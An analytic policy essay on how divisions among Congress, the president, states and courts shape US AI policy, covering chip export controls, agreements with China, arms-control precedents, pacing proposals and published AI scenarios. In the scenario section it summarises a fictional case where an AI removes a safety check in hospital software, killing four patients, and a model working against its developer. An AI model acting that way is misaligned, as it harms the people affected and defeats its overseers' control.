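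The objection applies beyond the military. When Congress, the president and the states block one another, AI development continues, and companies decide by default what to train, when to release it and which uses to forbid. If a court fight delays a president's order for a year, the companies keep making those choices during that year. Division among public bodies also does little about secret loyalties inside a company, because finding them requires someone with the legal power and staff to inspect its models.

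Defenders of divided power can reply that the department could always have stopped using Claude, and that Anthropic had offered to help it change suppliers. The department instead wanted to use Claude on its own terms. Defenders can also say that Thayer's complaint about unelected executives is a better reason to let Congress decide than to let the defense secretary decide alone through a contract clause. Congress is elected and could vote on whether the military may use AI to kill without human approval or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans.

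Thayer's side can fairly answer that Congress had not settled either question by the time Hegseth set his deadline, and that a military at war cannot wait for it. If one company built models far better than any rival's, its terms of service would in effect become national policy. The safeguard argument is strongest when several companies have similarly capable models, but that is also when one company's refusal matters least.

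The two arguments conflict less over powers that Congress could define in advance. The Defense Production Act is an obvious place to start, because most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. At the next renewal, Congress could let the president make companies fill military orders first, but require congressional approval before he lets one company use its competitors' data centers. If he vetoed the bill, he would risk losing the act's other expiring powers.

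## What domestic division does to competition and agreements with China

Export-control law lets the president decide which advanced AI chips American companies may sell to China, and in December 2026 Congress was close to taking back part of that power. Leaders of both parties want to keep the best chips from China, yet the rules have changed direction several times since 2022. Domestic division has an uncertain effect on the American lead in AI, but a clearer one on agreements, because Beijing has good reason to doubt that one president's promise will bind the next.

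### How the chip rules changed direction

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the first broad controls on China's access to advanced chips, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The Biden administration spent the next two years closing gaps in the controls. In October 2023 it extended license requirements for chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024 it added 140 organizations to its list of restricted buyers, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

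President Trump's second administration mostly loosened the rules at first. In May 2025 it dropped Biden's country-by-country limits. In April it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fit within American limits, but it let the sales resume in July (Built In, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*). In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay the government 25 percent of the proceeds (O'Callaghan, Dunn and Ordonez, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for such sales and began deciding case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

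Chinese companies had meanwhile gotten around the controls by renting American chips in data centers outside China. On November 16, 2026, the bureau moved to stop this. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, according to The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026). TPP, or total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

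The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Congress was also preparing to put some restrictions into law. Leaders of both chambers agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out their terms:

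- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls.

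Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the defense bill for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of December 4, Congress had not voted on the final text.

### Which changes came from disagreement at home

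The table gives the most likely main cause of each change. Several had more than one.

| Change | Direction | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to December 2024: first controls and later additions | Tighter | Judgment that China's military could benefit |
| April 2025: halt to H20 sales | Tighter | Concern that the chips could end up in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025: end of country-by-country limits | Looser | New president, with objections from industry and allies |
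| July 2025: H20 sales resume | Looser | Trade bargain with China, helped by Nvidia's lobbying |
| December 2025 to January 2026: H200 sales allowed | Looser | New judgment that selling older chips helps the United States |
| November 2026: remote-access rule | Tighter | A known loophole, with pressure from Congress |
| December 2026: chip bills in the defense bill | Tighter | Congress reacting against the president |

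China caused much of the July 2025 H20 reversal. It had cut off exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronics and weapons, in response to Trump's tariffs. In June the two governments agreed in London that China would speed up those exports and the United States would lift some restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on July 16 that the H20 decision was part of those talks, according to Caixin Global (2025). Officials also argued that selling the chips was wise. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would set the world's standards, Fortune (2025) reported.

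In January 2026, days after the H200 rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bipartisan bill to let Congress review chip sales the way it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). In March the same committee passed a chip-tracking bill 42–0. In the clearest case of domestic disagreement, Nvidia had lobbied a similar measure out of the 2025 defense bill with White House support. By April, Esposito and Sergi (2026) described a "triangular standoff" between Congress, the White House and the chip industry.

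The November rule is harder to classify. The Bureau of Industry and Security had worked on it for some time, but published it a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. He had admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Nvidia soon reinstated him. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and ordered the rule. Perhaps the Commerce Department had lost control of its own policy, or wanted others to be held responsible for it.

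Only one of these reversals followed a change of president. The others came within a single presidency while one party controlled Congress, so a forecaster who looked only at elections would have missed most of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a steady expansion of controls since 2022, though "in fits and starts". On that reading, division affected the timing of the controls more than their overall direction.

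### Which way division pushes the American lead

Domestic division can shrink the American lead by slowing data center construction, and local opposition has probably done this slightly. Erratic export rules can also shrink it, since Chinese companies keep the chips they buy while the rules are loose. But allowing H200 sales to China seems to have mattered little. Nvidia reported that these sales brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Schoeff, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*). Smuggling and remote access, both of which depend on weak enforcement, probably helped Chinese companies more.

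Division can also protect the lead by blocking rules that would slow American companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A company producing two such models a year would wait 120 to 180 days in total. Researchers could do other work meanwhile, so the real delay would be shorter, but it could still exceed any delay county boards have caused. If disagreement in Washington kills the proposal, companies will avoid that delay.

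How much of its lead the United States would lose in a slowdown depends on how Chinese laboratories make progress. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, argues that these laboratories largely build on American advances, so slowing the United States slows China too. If American laboratories pause for four months, a Chinese laboratory that is six months behind and depends on copying their methods soon runs short of new ideas to copy and gains much less than four months. One that can make its own discoveries and has enough chips gains nearly all four.

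Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official now at Stanford, argues in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China compete separately over the best models, computing power, whose technology other countries use, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. An advantage in one does not automatically carry over to the others. American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent, but Kahl thinks the gap between their models is already marginal for many everyday uses. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different areas. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which Kahl wrote with Jim Mitre, describes at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organizations and another to bring it into the economy.

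Kahl's argument implies that domestic division could affect some parts of the competition with China and not others. Opposition to data centers threatens American computing power but not the quality of the research. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic took one of the best models away from the military without slowing Anthropic's training. Reversals in export policy matter most in the competition over whose technology other countries use, because foreign buyers want to know that their suppliers can deliver next year. Industry groups used this argument against the chip-tracking bill, warning that it would reinforce the idea that American products "cannot be trusted". They had an interest in the outcome, but a government in Malaysia or Brazil that needed no license in October 2026 and needed one in November might well agree.

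The main weakness in Kahl's argument is its assumption that a lead in one area doesn't carry over to others. If AI systems soon did most AI research, as in *AI 2027*, the country with the best models could use them to design better chips, robots and weapons. The competition would then be closer to a single race, and a few months of delay would matter far more.

### Why American promises are hard to believe

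An agreement with China to limit AI would need lasting support in Washington. If the president submitted it as a treaty, it would need the votes of at least 11 Republicans in the Senate that meets in January 2027, assuming every senator voted. In 1996 President Clinton was the first leader to sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate voted it down in 1999.

Presidents therefore make most international agreements without the Senate, but these agreements are easier to drop. In March 2015, while President Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear program, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republicans wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the resulting deal in 2018. Cotton is now the main Senate sponsor of the chip-tracking bill.

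Courts add further doubt, since a promise between governments does not necessarily bind companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspectors into private American factories, so Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets officials seek a warrant when an owner refuses. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection he thinks threatens national security. An AI agreement that let Chinese inspectors into a company's data centers would probably need a similar law, and a president could use a similar exception to block inspections and make the agreement ineffective.

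Judges sometimes uphold international agreements that the Senate never voted on. To free American hostages in 1981, President Carter promised Iran that the United States would end lawsuits against it in American courts. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. Congress has no similar history of accepting orders to stop training AI models, and the Court's 2026 tariff ruling suggests that it would read old emergency laws narrowly.

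Congress can also take away what a president has already offered. Trump gave China access to American chips in exchange for rare earths in 2025, but under the AI Overwatch Act Congress could block licenses for similar sales. Senate Democrats demanded votes on the chip bills at a press conference during President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. By July, Beijing had already denounced the plan to include those bills in the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In Robert Putnam's terms, Congress was shrinking the set of deals that Trump could deliver.

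In *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017), the political scientist Kenneth Schultz reviewed existing research, votes in Congress and recent cases, but did not run a new statistical test. He concluded that polarization makes it harder for presidents to win bipartisan support for treaties and the use of force, and harder for the parties to agree on what went wrong after a failure. It also makes policy swing more between administrations, which weakens American promises, and gives foreign governments more chances to interfere. Chip policy only partly fits his warning about swings, because most of its reversals happened without a change of party.

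The political scientist Rachel Myrick tested how American polarization looks from abroad with a survey experiment in Britain. Respondents she first prompted to think about that polarization viewed Britain's relationship with the United States less favorably. Chinese officials are a very different audience from the British public. They probably know more about American politics, and they trust the United States less to begin with.

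### What has made arms agreements last

Arms control is the closest precedent for an agreement on AI because it also required rivals to limit something both wanted. The table covers some of the best-known cases.

| Agreement | Approval in the United States | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Senate, 88–2 | Lasted 30 years, until President George W. Bush withdrew |
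| SALT II limits on nuclear weapons, 1979 | Never reached a Senate vote | Both sides mostly kept to it until 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Senate, 93–5 | Eliminated 2,692 missiles. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | None | Collapsed in 2002 and 2003 |
| New START limits on nuclear weapons, 2010 | Senate, 71–26 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
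| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | None | Trump withdrew in 2018 |

Broad domestic approval helped agreements last, but it was not always necessary and was not enough on its own. SALT II held for years without it because each side preferred the limits to a faster buildup by the other. The agreement with North Korea had trouble on both sides. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing and were reluctant to pay for the fuel oil the United States had promised, while North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium.

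Inspection probably mattered more for the treaties that reduced weapons. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched the gates of a privately run rocket plant in Magna, Utah, for 13 years, while Americans did the same at a Russian factory. So a rival's inspectors can work at an American company's site for years if the Senate has agreed and the other side accepts the same treatment. AI may be easier to inspect in one respect. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's estimates that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. But AI improves every few months, unlike missiles, so an agreement would need frequent revision, and each revision could reopen the domestic dispute over it.

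### When ratification makes a promise stronger

The same hurdles that stop many agreements can make the approved ones easier to believe. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), the political scientist Lisa Martin argues that involving legislatures early makes a country's promises more credible, because approval shows that the people who must pass laws and spend money intend to do so. Getting a treaty through the Senate also takes a two-thirds vote, which requires support from both parties, and the next president will probably belong to one of them. China has no independent legislature, so its leader has no comparable way to prove that a promise has support beyond the top of the party.

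There is some evidence that Senate approval makes agreements last longer. Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) compared thousands of American agreements from 1982 to 2012 and found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. But presidents tend to send the Senate agreements that already have wide support, and those might have lasted anyway.

Senate consent could help an AI agreement with China survive changes of president, but the Senate might refuse it. Suppose that a president signs a ten-year agreement in 2029, as in *AI 2040*, so that it must survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. To use invented numbers, if its chance of surviving each election is 50 percent without Senate consent and 80 percent with it, its chance of lasting ten years is 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5) without consent and 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) with it. A proposed treaty is then more likely to pass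 and last than an agreement made without the Senate only if the chance of consent is above 39 percent (0.25 / 0.64). A president who expected worse odds would do better to avoid the Senate, although Beijing would trust a ratified treaty more.

Ratification does not legally prevent a later president from leaving a treaty. When Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, some members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. Congress can try to prevent such withdrawals. A law passed in December 2023 forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, though a president might challenge it in court.

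### Whether a threat from China unites the country

The main objection to treating domestic division as important is that Americans set it aside when they face a foreign threat. On this view, rivalry with China would push the United States toward unity, and more strongly as AI became more dangerous. The chip bills offer some support, since a 42–0 committee vote is rare on any subject. At the December 3 hearing with Huang, Scott said senators were "of one mind" on national security, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had never met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

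The same hearing showed how little this agreement settled. Both parties saw the threat, but they also used it against each other. Warren blamed the Trump administration for letting Nvidia profit at the country's expense. The Republican-led committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, if he did not appear on December 17. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump publicly supported Huang and had called him twice during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia. Three months earlier, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had accused Trump of "handing China the technology", and the White House had replied that Democrats stood by while Biden did the same.

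Rachel Myrick's research suggests that it is normal for Americans to stay divided when they face an external threat. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021) tested the idea that American foreign policy became polarized because the country lost a common enemy. A threat could unite people by giving politicians information about an adversary that leads both parties to the same response, or by making people feel more American and less partisan. Myrick used computer analysis of congressional speeches to see whether security threats made the parties talk about adversaries in more similar ways, and opinion polls to see whether threats made voters dislike the other party less. She also ran a survey experiment that heightened the threat from China for some respondents. External threats explained little of the polarization in any of these areas. Instead, people's responses to a threat reflected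 the politics of the time.

Myrick's China experiment used a survey, and reading about a threat is much milder than living through an attack. Real attacks have united Congress. Three days after September 11, 2001, it authorized the use of force with only one vote against. The unity did not last, and in October 2002 most House Democrats voted against authorizing war in Iraq. If a Chinese AI shut down American power plants, the president would probably get broad support for several months, long enough to take over data centers or merge laboratories. The contest over AI has so far gone on for years without such an event, which gives less reason to expect unity.

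An emergency can also make the United States look united when it is not. The president can act quickly under existing laws, so Beijing might see a single decision while Congress and the courts are still fighting over it. The policy could change as soon as the emergency ends or a judge rules against it.

### The response to calls for slower AI development

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter asking Washington to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, although they all compete with his company, Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

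Amodei's November plan turned the call into proposed legislation. Besides the waiting period, it would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules written for the industry's own benefit. Yet the plan was fairly close to the administration's own policy, which already required outside auditors.

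The charge has some merit. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than smaller rivals can, and the leaders who backed Amodei all run companies already near the front. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that companies began warning about China partly to avoid unwanted regulation, and Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) connects talk of a race to the removal of safety rules. A company invites suspicion if it used warnings about China to resist regulation and later asked for regulation.

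But a power to block training would bind the leading companies first, because only they train models that powerful. Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture would depend mostly on details such as whether smaller developers are exempt, who chooses the evaluators and whether the waiting period applies only to the strongest models. The companies also cannot easily agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Senators sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

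The debates over chip limits and pacing took place in the same months and both concerned rivalry with China, but they produced very different results. Chip limits mostly hurt Nvidia, its suppliers and Chinese buyers, and a senator can support them while promising to beat China. Pacing would require the United States to restrain its own companies, so its opponents can present it as helping China. A Chinese breakthrough would probably strengthen support for chip limits and weaken support for pacing. An accident with an American model could do the reverse. If an accident looked like a Chinese attack, people might disagree about which it was.

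The tools the employees asked for depend less on this argument. Even without a treaty or a vote to slow AI development, engineers can work out ways to check what a data center is doing. If a president later wanted an agreement with China, having tested equipment ready could save years, which might decide whether the agreement took effect before the next election.

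## Scenarios written around domestic division, and how to build one

Few published AI scenarios have an outcome determined by conflict among Americans. The closest ones start with an economic crisis, a fatal accident or a war, and political conflict mostly follows from that event or delays the response to it.

### An economic crisis in 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a fictional memo to investors, dated June 30, 2028. Citrini, a small investment research firm, called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak.

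The crisis starts when companies replace office workers with AI and spend much of the savings on more AI. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Because its AI spending rises even as its total costs fall, demand for AI keeps growing in a recession. The laid-off workers, many of them well paid, cut their spending. Companies that sell to them lose revenue and lay off more people. Software companies default on their loans, and the life insurers that hold those loans lose money.

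State governments then unintentionally make things worse. In November 2027, insurance regulators in New York and Iowa move to make insurers hold more capital against these loans. The insurers have to raise money or sell assets when few people are buying, and the market crashes that month. In Washington, Congress argues about payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing. In Citrini Research's scenario, the right warns that the tax would help China, the left suspects that AI companies would write it to suit themselves, and protesters blockade the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. None of this slows AI, but the deadlock deepens the recession and the public loses trust in the government.

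The economic argument is detailed but has a gap. Money that companies spend on AI becomes income for chipmakers, builders and shareholders, so the spiral works only if those recipients spend much less of it than the laid-off workers did. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal based on current economic data (Fortune, 2026). Citrini's scenario also put the Nasdaq above 30,000 by October 2026, but the index peaked that month at about 27,600.

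The Citrini memo gives the least support for its political part. In the memo, Congress stays deadlocked through more than a year of recession. In March 2020, however, the Senate passed a $2 trillion relief law 96–0 within weeks of the first pandemic shutdowns. A slow crisis that hits well-paid people first might not produce the same urgency, but the memo would need to explain who blocks which bill and why they keep doing so as unemployment rises. Even so, the memo may have affected markets. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a market dip that week may have been the first partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

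### A fatal accident and a party fight

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, each about a month behind. A rival's AI updates the software that dispenses medicine in a group of hospitals. Knowing the risk, it removes a safety check to speed up the software, and four patients die. Protests break out in several states. Congress passes a long-debated bill that makes the companies hand their models to the Department of Energy for testing and adds $1.5 billion for safety research. Later the president orders OpenBrain to shut down its best model and uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of the company's computing power to a competitor.

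Domestic events change the outcome here because they decide which company leads and whether anyone discovers that OpenBrain's model is working against it. But nobody with power resists for long. The bill passes within about two months of the release that led to the deaths, and OpenBrain loses most of its computers without suing. The scenario openly assumes that the government reacts "somewhat more competently" than in *AI 2027*. The bill has a real but slower precedent. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and a drug-safety bill stuck in Congress since 1933 became law about eight months later.

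AI could also become another issue that divides the parties. In this kind of scenario, AI replaces educated office workers, who lean Democratic, while business owners and manual workers, who lean Republican, get cheaper services. Each party sides with its own voters, unions strike, and AI policy swings with every election. People also use AI to send so many petitions and forms that courts and agencies cannot keep up, and frustrated citizens protest.

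The first half of that story fits 2026 poorly, because opposition to data centers and support for regulation crossed party lines. The second half is more plausible because it requires only that text be easy to produce and that the number of judges and clerks stay fixed. If lawsuits and objections take almost no effort to write, everyone who can block a decision has more ways to do it.

### Tabletop games with Congress, states or voters

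The best model for a game about domestic conflict is a set of four games about the 2020 presidential election, which did not involve AI. The Transition Integrity Project, a group of former officials, campaign staff and academics from both parties, ran them in June 2020. Teams played the two campaigns, elected officials of each party, federal officials, the media and the public. All the games came close to a constitutional crisis except the one that began with a clear victory for Joe Biden. In the game where Donald Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote, the players on Biden's side encouraged western states to threaten secession. The real dispute followed a fairly clear Biden victory, so the games were too optimistic about that case.

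AI games have so far mostly left out such a cast. In a July 2026 war game about a crisis over Taiwan, members of the House chose responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Real legislators took part, but they faced a foreign enemy, the situation most likely to unite them.

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have rehearsed something closer to domestic conflict. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), citing Axios, describes exercises about how the public and Washington might turn on the companies after a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that knocks out services such as banking. These exercises could change how companies behave in an emergency, but they are private and presumably meant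 to protect the companies, so they can't easily help anyone else plan.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

In an article that Kritik Bakış republished, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman ask who sets American AI strategy. They answer that Washington steers private companies indirectly, through export controls, research money, permits, immigration rules and government purchases. They think official statements may matter even more than some of these, because investors who hear that AI is a national priority expect friendly rules and take bigger risks. They warn that some laboratories would rather train models overseas, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser.

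The planning exercise combines three uncertainties, each with two values, into eight possible worlds. AI progress either leads to superintelligence or levels off for a long time, rivals can copy breakthroughs easily or only with difficulty, and China either races to build the best models or concentrates on using and spreading AI. Officials should choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, hedge against the worst worlds, and keep plans ready for all eight. The National Security Council would run the tests, and the intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds had changed.

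None of the three uncertainties concerns American politics. Sullivan and Feldman describe the country's strength as directing a decentralized system "toward shared goals", but they don't consider what happens when Congress, the president and the states disagree about the goals. They say planners could add more uncertainties. A fourth could be whether Washington can carry out its chosen plan, which would bring the number of worlds to 16.

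The new axis would matter most in their first world, where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. There they consider a new Manhattan Project that might need new legal powers or wider use of the Defense Production Act. If a court suspended the project for four months, the United States could lose a lead it might never recover. In their eighth world, where progress levels off, copying is easy and China is not racing, the government needs to do much less, and the same court order would do little harm.

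Division also complicates their advice to identify policies that officials can reverse. Reversible policies are useful when new evidence arrives, but companies may wait out a rule that the next president can cancel.

### AI 2027's political forecasts and what happened

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought their account of 2025 and 2026 was much better grounded than the rest of their scenario, because they could extend trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They had no similar trends for politics and included only a few political events before 2027, so the table also includes some events that the scenario places in 2027.

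| Subject | In *AI 2027* | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public approval | In July 2027, 25% approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove | In one poll, 26% felt positive about AI in general and 46% negative |
| Protest | 10,000 people protest in Washington in late 2026 | 833 local groups opposed data centers by March, and voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local measures |
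| Military use | The Defense Department quietly expands its contracts in late 2026, but its own bureaucracy slows it down | The department blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused its terms |
| Government attention | AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities in February 2027 | The White House was already approving advanced models before release |
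| Regulation | Companies that have fallen behind ask for rules in July 2027 and fail | Three states had frontier safety laws, Congress had none, and leading companies were asking for federal rules |
| Chip exports | Controls keep China short of chips in 2026, and tighten in August 2027 | The president loosened controls in 2025 and January 2026, then tightened them in November |

The scenario was right that AI would be unpopular. It may also prove right about the size of the gap, since its figures are for one company in mid-2027. But Congress became alarmed earlier than in the scenario, where this happens only after the leak in October 2027. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes how warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity alarmed Congress in September 2026. The scenario missed this mostly because it assumed that one company would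 keep its best models secret, so the error has little to do with treating the country as one actor.

Four other misses do come from that assumption. The story has no state laws because its states have no power over AI. Its protesters go to Washington and achieve nothing, whereas real opponents stopped projects by going to county boards. Its Defense Department and leading laboratory are partners hindered only by paperwork, whereas the real ones had a contract dispute that ended up in two courts. Its export policy moves in one direction, while the real one changed with trade talks, lobbying and pressure from Congress.

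These misses barely affected the scenario's estimate of who has the chips. It gave China about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and Colin Kahl put Chinese firms at about 10 percent. This suggests that a forecaster who ignores domestic politics can still forecast computing power roughly correctly over a year or two, but not the rules or the government's relationship with the laboratories.

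*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's February review of its own forecasts, found that progress on measurable items, such as test scores, revenue and computing power, was running at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. The review covered no political forecasts, partly because the scenario made almost none for 2025, and the list of things to watch in 2026 had none either. Based on the slower pace and further adjustments, the project moved its estimate for the step from automated coding to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 2028 election and the transfer of power would then fall within that period.

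Forecasts of domestic politics can be made and graded. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted a backlash against data centers that would become a campaign issue and affect the 2026 results. Its editors graded this partly right because only the first part clearly came true. Of the 69 predictions they have graded, 33 were right and 13 partly right.

### Why writers leave domestic conflict out

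The clearest evidence comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which published its method. Its team listed possible influences on AI and kept nine. It dropped public backlash and the 2024 American presidential election as "upstream", meaning that they affect AI mainly by changing other factors on the list. The team expected the election to influence export controls, the release of open models and the rivalry with China.

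That is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same cause twice, but it can hide connections between the remaining factors. If one election affects three of them, they will tend to change together, and a writer who has removed the election has no reason to expect this. The team checked pairs and triplets of factors for inconsistencies, which finds impossible combinations but not ones that are much more likely than they look.

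The number of combinations is another obstacle. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds, which CFG reduced to about ten. Adding four domestic factors would have given 8,192. The AI Futures Project also limited what it varied in its scenario about competing AIs. It changed two main things from *AI 2027* and kept the dates the same, because changing too many things at once would "muddy the analysis".

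Expertise probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. *AI 2027* was written by a former OpenAI researcher, a champion forecaster, a computer science student and a blogger, but also by Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy group. CFG consulted 20 experts and mentions specialists in forecasting, Chinese AI policy, American national security and biological risks. It doesn't mention anyone who studies Congress, the states or elections, but it lists only examples.

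One reader commented on an AI Futures Project post that every scenario contains unstated answers to questions such as "Who can override whom?" Another thought it a mistake to expect the United States to behave rationally, citing its tariffs and export policy. One of the project's writers replied that he did not claim nations always act on their incentives, but that a plan should be rated lower if it works only when a major actor ignores them. That test still assumes each nation has one set of incentives, so it would not count against a plan that suits the country as a whole but gives 41 senators a reason to block it.

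Writers may also avoid domestic division because of their intended readers, although this is more of an inference. An official who commissions a scenario wants to know what to do, and may not welcome a story in which a court stops her or her president defies a court. The advice to have intelligence agencies track the signs raises a related problem, because these agencies are supposed to stay out of American politics. The AI Futures Project has a different audience. The author who replied to readers ranked being correct first, writing for a wide public second and reaching powerful groups perhaps third.

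Writers who name parties also risk losing half their readers. *AI 2027* refers to "the opposition party" without naming either party, and its author said the team talks with partisans on both sides. The reaction to the Transition Integrity Project's election simulations shows why a writer might be careful. In September 2020 Michael Anton, a former Trump official, presented them as evidence that Democrats were planning a coup, even though Republicans had taken part. A writer can reduce this risk by writing two versions for each party, one in which it wins and one in which it blocks the other party.

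### From a decision to a set of branches

A writer can add domestic division to an existing forecast in four stages. First, they pick a few decisions that would change the speed, location, control or regulation of AI. Second, they list everyone who can block each decision and the power each would use. Third, they give each step a probability, assuming all earlier steps have succeeded. Finally, they turn the outcomes that differ most into stories.

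The table applies this to a federal law that requires safety tests before companies release frontier models. All the probabilities are illustrative rather than measured, and 80 percent stands for "likely".

| Step | Who can block it | Chance of success | Chance that the process stops here | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the law | 41 senators, or a committee chair | 80% | 20% | State laws remain the main binding rules |
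| The president signs it | The president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override him | 80% | 16% | The White House keeps approving models without a statute, and the next president can stop |
| The testing office gets money and staff | Congress's spending committees, or the Commerce Secretary | 80% | 13% | A few testers delay every model or approve nearly all of them |
| Courts leave the rule in force | A company that sues and a judge who agrees | 80% | 10% | Companies release untested models while the case continues |
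| The next president enforces it | The winner in 2028 | 80% | 8% | The law stays in force, but few tests take place |

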